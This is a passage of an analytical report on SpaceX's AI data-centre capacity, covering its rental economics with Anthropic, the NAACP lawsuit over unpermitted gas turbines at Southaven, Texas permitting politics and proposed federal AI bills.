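SpaceX's other option is to use the capacity itself. It would not need a tenant, but its own products would have to earn the money. If it kept 6.5 GW, it would give up about $78 billion a year in rent at the ordinary rate. Everything in the AI segment apart from the known rent, including advertising on X and Cursor, brought in at most $2.1 billion in the third quarter, or $8.4 billion at an annual rate. Those sales would have to grow more than ninefold to match the rent.

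Musk expects Grok Bot, an assistant that works like a virtual employee, to eventually use most of the company's compute. He told analysts in October that he had never seen a product grow so fast, and SpaceX was about to offer it widely to businesses. It is too new for the third-quarter figures to show whether it can earn that much.

His remarks to employees were less confident. According to press reports cited by TMTPost, Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August and told them that revenue per GPU mattered more than test scores. SpaceX closed its AI companion project in September and broke up the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator in November. Measured by revenue per GPU, renting to Anthropic was still the better use of most of the chips.

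## Permits, lawsuits and political limits

A court order against the temporary gas turbines at Southaven is the legal limit most likely to affect SpaceX soon. It could remove up to about 1 GW of power until the permanent plant is ready in July 2027. A pause on new approvals in Texas could delay a similar or larger amount of new capacity from 2027 to 2028. The federal bills on AI would come too late to slow construction in 2027, but they could change the value of the chips afterwards.

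| Limit | What it could delay | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Southaven's temporary turbines | Up to about 1 GW of power | Until about July 2027 | Request to the court, no known decision |
| Noise lawsuit at Southaven | Probably nothing | – | No known ruling |
| Pause on new approvals in Texas | 1 GW or more, at sites without permits | About seven months from 19 January 2027 | Campaign promise |
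| End of the Texas tax break | Nothing, but it would raise costs | – | Bill with support from both parties |
| Federal approval before a model's release | No sites, but new models would earn later | Unknown | Bill |
| Federal limits on the growth of capabilities | No sites, but some chips could sit idle | From mid-2028 at the earliest | Discussion draft |

### Which permits gas turbines need

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, requires a company to get one permit before it builds a major source of pollution and another to operate it. The construction permit normally requires the best available pollution controls, which for a large gas turbine usually means a catalyst in the exhaust. State and local agencies issue most permits, under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve. The Shelby County Health Department issues them in Memphis,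 and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) in Southaven.

Regulators judge a plant by its potential to emit, which is the amount it would release running at full power all year. A plant of simple-cycle turbines generally needs the construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the potential emissions of the first 27 turbines at Southaven at more than 1,700 tons, about seven times the threshold. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents the plaintiffs.

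SpaceX's AI unit relied on an exemption from air permitting for its turbines in Mississippi. The state doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that its turbines qualified because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than twelve months.

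The plaintiffs' lawyers say the wheels make no difference. Under the federal definition quoted by Gizmodo, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself or move while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". Earthjustice also says the EPA ruled in early 2026 that turbines like these need permits before they can run.

The company has faced the same complaint in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the plaintiffs, says the company ran at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The turbines still at the first Colossus have permits and serve as backup, so the exemption now matters mostly at Southaven.

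### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. The plaintiffs allege that the companies installed gas turbines at Southaven without permits between August and December 2025, and that by April there were at least 27, able to generate 495 MW. They want the court to stop the turbines until the companies have permits and pollution controls, and to impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

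The penalties are unlikely to change SpaceX's plans. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, or twelve days of Anthropic's rent at the full rate, and courts often award much less. An order to stop the turbines would be far more serious.

The plaintiffs asked for such an order on 6 May, the Mississippi Free Press reported. By then they counted 33 turbines, which they said could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the plant is probably the largest industrial source of these gases in greater Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of over 5,000 tons. That is roughly what 69 turbines would emit at the rate alleged for the first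 33, so it probably covers the whole fleet. All these figures are potential emissions, so they overstate what the turbines have released.

xAI's main defence was that its turbines were mobile and that it had relied on the regulator's word. It also argued that the NAACP couldn't sue on behalf of its members, and that the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue polluters is unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Other companies have tried the constitutional argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025, according to Our Tupelo.

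Judge Debra M. Brown rejected all these arguments on 30 October. She agreed that MDEQ had told xAI about the exemption but said the agency's view didn't bind the court. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. In *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, Ireland (2026) stresses Brown's finding that the NAACP has the right to sue.

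Brown was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she has not found that xAI broke the law. But she rejected the company's best argument, and because she did so on a point of law, new evidence about the turbines is unlikely to change that. The NAACP now looks more likely than not to win on the permits. xAI's reliance on MDEQ could still reduce the penalties, since a court may take good faith into account.

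The company could also point to its permit for a 41-turbine plant at the same site. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* reports the NAACP's answer that this permit is for a plant the company had not built. The permit covers future turbines with their own controls, so it has little bearing on the ones on trailers.

### The federal government's attempt to end the case

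In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked Brown to dismiss the lawsuit. On 19 October she ruled that the government could join the case but couldn't end it. She reasoned that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments choose not to enforce the Act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case, asking Brown to declare that the lawsuit can't proceed over its objection. The claim relies largely on the argument she had just rejected, so the government probably has a better chance on appeal. However, the appeals court had already refused to pause the case, according to Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

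The government also says the turbines matter to national security because they help power Grok. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, told the court that Grok had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. xAI similarly told the appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

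This argument is weakened by the fact that SpaceX rents a large part of Colossus II to Anthropic and others. If the site lost some of its power, SpaceX could give Grok priority and leave its tenants with less computing capacity, which would be a commercial problem rather than a military one. Stanley's warning about losing reserve computing capacity is harder to dismiss, because a reserve has to be available before anyone needs it. Brown called national security irrelevant to the government's motion to dismiss, but she would probably have to consider it before stopping the turbines, since judges weigh the public interest in deciding on injunctions.

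The court had not decided the request for an injunction by late October, and no later decision is known. In late November, Earthjustice's page on the case still listed the 30 October ruling as the latest development.

### What a shutdown would do to SpaceX's power supply

SpaceXAI had switched off 11 of the 69 temporary turbines by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). At about 17 MW each, the other 58 could supply roughly 1 GW, enough for almost 0.9 GW of chips and their cooling.

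Reports differ on when the last turbine will leave. Nguyen reported that all would be gone by 2027, while Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, gives a date around July 2027. Lin reports that MDEQ let some turbines stay five months beyond their twelve-month limit because the permanent plant was late. Turbines that arrived in summer 2025 would then leave around the end of 2026, and those that arrived in 2026 could stay until summer 2027. If so, the gap between the last turbine leaving and the permanent plant opening would be shorter than "by 2027" suggests.

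If Brown stopped all the remaining turbines in December or January, SpaceX could lose up to 1 GW for six or seven months. If the TVA connection replaced most of that power, the delay would mainly affect MiniHard, Gun Range and Spam. An order in the spring would do much less damage because fewer turbines would be left to stop.

Brown could also choose a timetable close to the one MDEQ has accepted, which seems more likely than an immediate shutdown. That would reduce the pollution without suddenly cutting off a site that the military says it uses. The plaintiffs would object, with some justification, that this lets the company finish what it planned to do anyway.

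### Noise, house purchases and local benefits

Residents filed a separate class action over noise in June 2026. KFYI's *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that the noise affects more than 10,000 people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing In Fight To Keep Gas* reports that residents describe near-constant noise and vibration, which they say has made them lose sleep and lowered the value of their homes. NAACP members told the court in the pollution case that they spend less time in their gardens and invite family over less often.

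These accounts come from people who are suing, and no court has tested them yet. They are still believable, because the nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and turbines run through the night. Sound measurements at the houses would be better evidence of the noise, but they would help less with property values, since house prices also depend on other changes in the area.

SpaceX could settle some of the complaints cheaply by buying houses, as Knuhtsen and colleagues describe. Buying 300 homes at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $90 million, less than one day of Anthropic's full rent. But the 10,000 people affected would fill about 4,000 homes at 2.5 people each, so most of them would still live there.

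Removing the temporary turbines should also help, though the 41 permanent ones will stay. The lawsuit is more likely to end in compensation or sound barriers than in a closure, so it probably won't delay any capacity. However, an order restricting the turbines at night would delay capacity, because the data centres need power at all hours.

Supporters point to the size of the project, which SuperTalk Mississippi describes as a $20 billion data centre. Governor Tate Reeves told the court that a shutdown would immediately disrupt Mississippi's economy. Southaven is also getting $40 million for new city facilities from the land swap.

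Harress reports that the Southaven development should create only 100 long-term jobs, or one for every $200 million invested. Construction employs many more people, but only while it lasts. Data centres in Mississippi also receive large tax incentives, some lasting decades. Without the terms of SpaceX's own deals, it isn't possible to say whether Southaven and the state will gain more than they give up.

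Electricity bills are another local worry. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy has admitted that ordinary customers could pay part of the roughly $20 billion cost of power infrastructure for a Meta data centre. The risk is lower at Southaven, because SpaceX is paying for its own gas plant and for the lines and transformers of its TVA connection.

### Texas after the election

Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott on 3 November after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centre approvals. She said it would last until the Texas legislature had passed protections for residents. According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), she wants those laws to require developers to use licensed union labour, give up non-disclosure agreements and show that households won't pay more for power or water. She would also end subsidies and give communities a say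 over where data centres go.

Abbott had already imposed a narrower pause. On 21 September he told the state's environmental commission, which issues air permits and some construction permits, to approve nothing for data centres until the grid operator and the water agency had finished their reviews. Advocacy groups found that some construction permits had gone through an automated system despite the pause. The commission then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications.

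The commission was issuing permits again by 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost. One of the first went to a gas plant for SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). The plant's 35 turbines will produce about 750 MW, enough for about 650 MW of chips after allowing 15% for cooling and losses. The project would therefore cost about $37 billion per gigawatt of chips, close to what SpaceX seems to be spending elsewhere.

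Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She can then replace Abbott's instructions to the agencies and choose who chairs the environmental and utility commissions. She can nominate new commissioners only when seats open, and the state Senate has to confirm them, so she may have to work with Abbott's appointees for some time. The commission obeyed Abbott's request for a pause, which suggests that a governor can get one without a new law, but a developer might challenge a longer pause in court.

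The labour rules and the end of the tax break would have to pass the legislature, which meets from 12 January. Most laws it passes in the spring would take effect on 1 September 2027. If Hinojosa stopped new permits on her first day and kept the pause until that date, the pause would last a little over seven months. SpaceX takes four or five months to build a site, so one that had to wait until September would probably not be finished by the end of 2027.

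Starbase's first 650 MW is fairly safe, because states find it much harder to withdraw a permit than to refuse one. Later stages at Starbase and any data centre at TeraFab are more at risk. SpaceXAI had also looked at Texas sites for a complex that could match its Memphis ones, which Bickerton estimates were at about 1 GW when the search became public. A pause could therefore easily delay 1 GW, and possibly much more, because SpaceX needed about 7.3 GW from sites where it hadn't started building by early November, and some of those sites are probably in Texas.

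Deutsche Bank analysts warned in the week of the election that SpaceX's construction in Texas could face delays, IT之家 reported. The Starbase plant has since received its permit, so the warning now applies mainly to later projects. Vaughan is more optimistic in *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions*.

Hinojosa may also compromise. She has said since the election that she doesn't hate data centres and looks forward to working with Musk if it benefits Texans, even though he spent about $224 million on Texas politics this cycle, mostly to support a Republican candidate for the US Senate. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think Abbott's late approvals made an early deal less likely, because Democrats will now expect her to be firmer. In an August poll by the University of Texas, 57% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, so a pause wouldn't hurt her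 much politically.

### Tax breaks and other states

Since 2015, Texas has exempted large data centres from sales tax on eligible purchases for up to 20 years each. In the 31-seat state Senate, 23 members support repeal, including the Republican chair of the Finance Committee, so this is a more serious threat than most campaign promises.

Losing the exemption would cost SpaceX at most $1.5 billion in state sales tax, which is 6.25% of the whole $24 billion for Starbase. At the ordinary rent, 650 MW brings in about $7.8 billion a year, so a fully rented site would earn the tax back in a little over two months. Developers who charge lower rents or borrow at higher rates would be hurt more.

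Other states are moving in the same direction. New York stopped approving the largest new data centres in July, and Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race in Georgia after campaigning for a statewide pause. On 3 November, ten states held votes on 41 local data centre measures, and voters opposed development in 40 of them. Data centres were already controversial in these places, so the results somewhat exaggerate national opposition. But a Gallup poll in March found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

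SpaceX has no known sites in New York or Georgia, so neither state directly delays any of its capacity. Its planned 6 GW site in Arizona would be a much bigger loss if officials there took a similar approach, though probably not in 2027.

### Why limits can raise the value of existing data centres

A pause on approvals usually does not affect data centres that are already running. Demand for AI keeps growing while supply grows more slowly, so customers bid more for existing capacity. Palihapitiya assumes this when he argues that SpaceX could cancel its contracts and charge more.

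SpaceX would not necessarily gain from such limits, because it is also one of the companies trying to build the most. Suppose it planned to rent out 6.5 GW at the ordinary rate of $12 billion per gigawatt, for $78 billion a year, and limits delayed 2 GW of that. To earn the same amount from the remaining 4.5 GW, it would have to charge about $17 billion per gigawatt, or 44% more. It would gain if rents rose by more than that, or if the limits mostly affected its competitors. This calculation slightly overstates the harm to SpaceX, since it leaves out the money SpaceX would not yet have to spend on the delayed 2 GW.

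Investors seemed to expect a loss. IT之家 reported that shares in SpaceX and Tesla fell after the election results, although AI shares generally were falling at the time. In the Southaven case, an order against the turbines would reduce the output of capacity that SpaceX has already built, unlike a pause on new projects.

### Federal limits on AI

Musk has said that Anthropic must allow for a worst case in which restrictions on AI prevent it from using its compute. This risk differs from slow sales because customers might still want to use Claude, but the law would stop Anthropic from serving them or training the next model.

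Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would restrict the use of compute:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
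- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably leave the least compute idle.

Requiring approval before release would delay income from a new model. Anthropic could keep serving its older models in the meantime, and its chips would stay in use as long as it was short of capacity for those models. A delay of many months would do more damage, because customers might move to a competitor whose model had already been approved.

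Limits on capabilities could affect more of Anthropic's compute, since more than two-thirds of its compute spending goes to research and development. Halving that use would free roughly 0.7 to 0.8 GW of the 2 to 2.5 GW that Anthropic seems to have had running in the third quarter. Anthropic could use some of the freed chips to serve customers or test models for safety. It would face serious trouble only if the limit also reduced demand, for example because customers had been waiting for better models.

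The SAFE AI Act is a small risk to the current contracts because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, about a year after Anthropic becomes free to leave SpaceX.

Another 10 GW would be much more exposed to changes in the law, because it would arrive later. Anthropic would owe rent on chips it might not be allowed to use fully, so it would have good reason to insist on a short notice period or a clause that lets it leave if the law changes. SpaceX's lenders would want a contract that is harder to leave, because a law that restricted Claude would probably restrict Grok too, and SpaceX couldn't count on its own models to fill the empty data centres.
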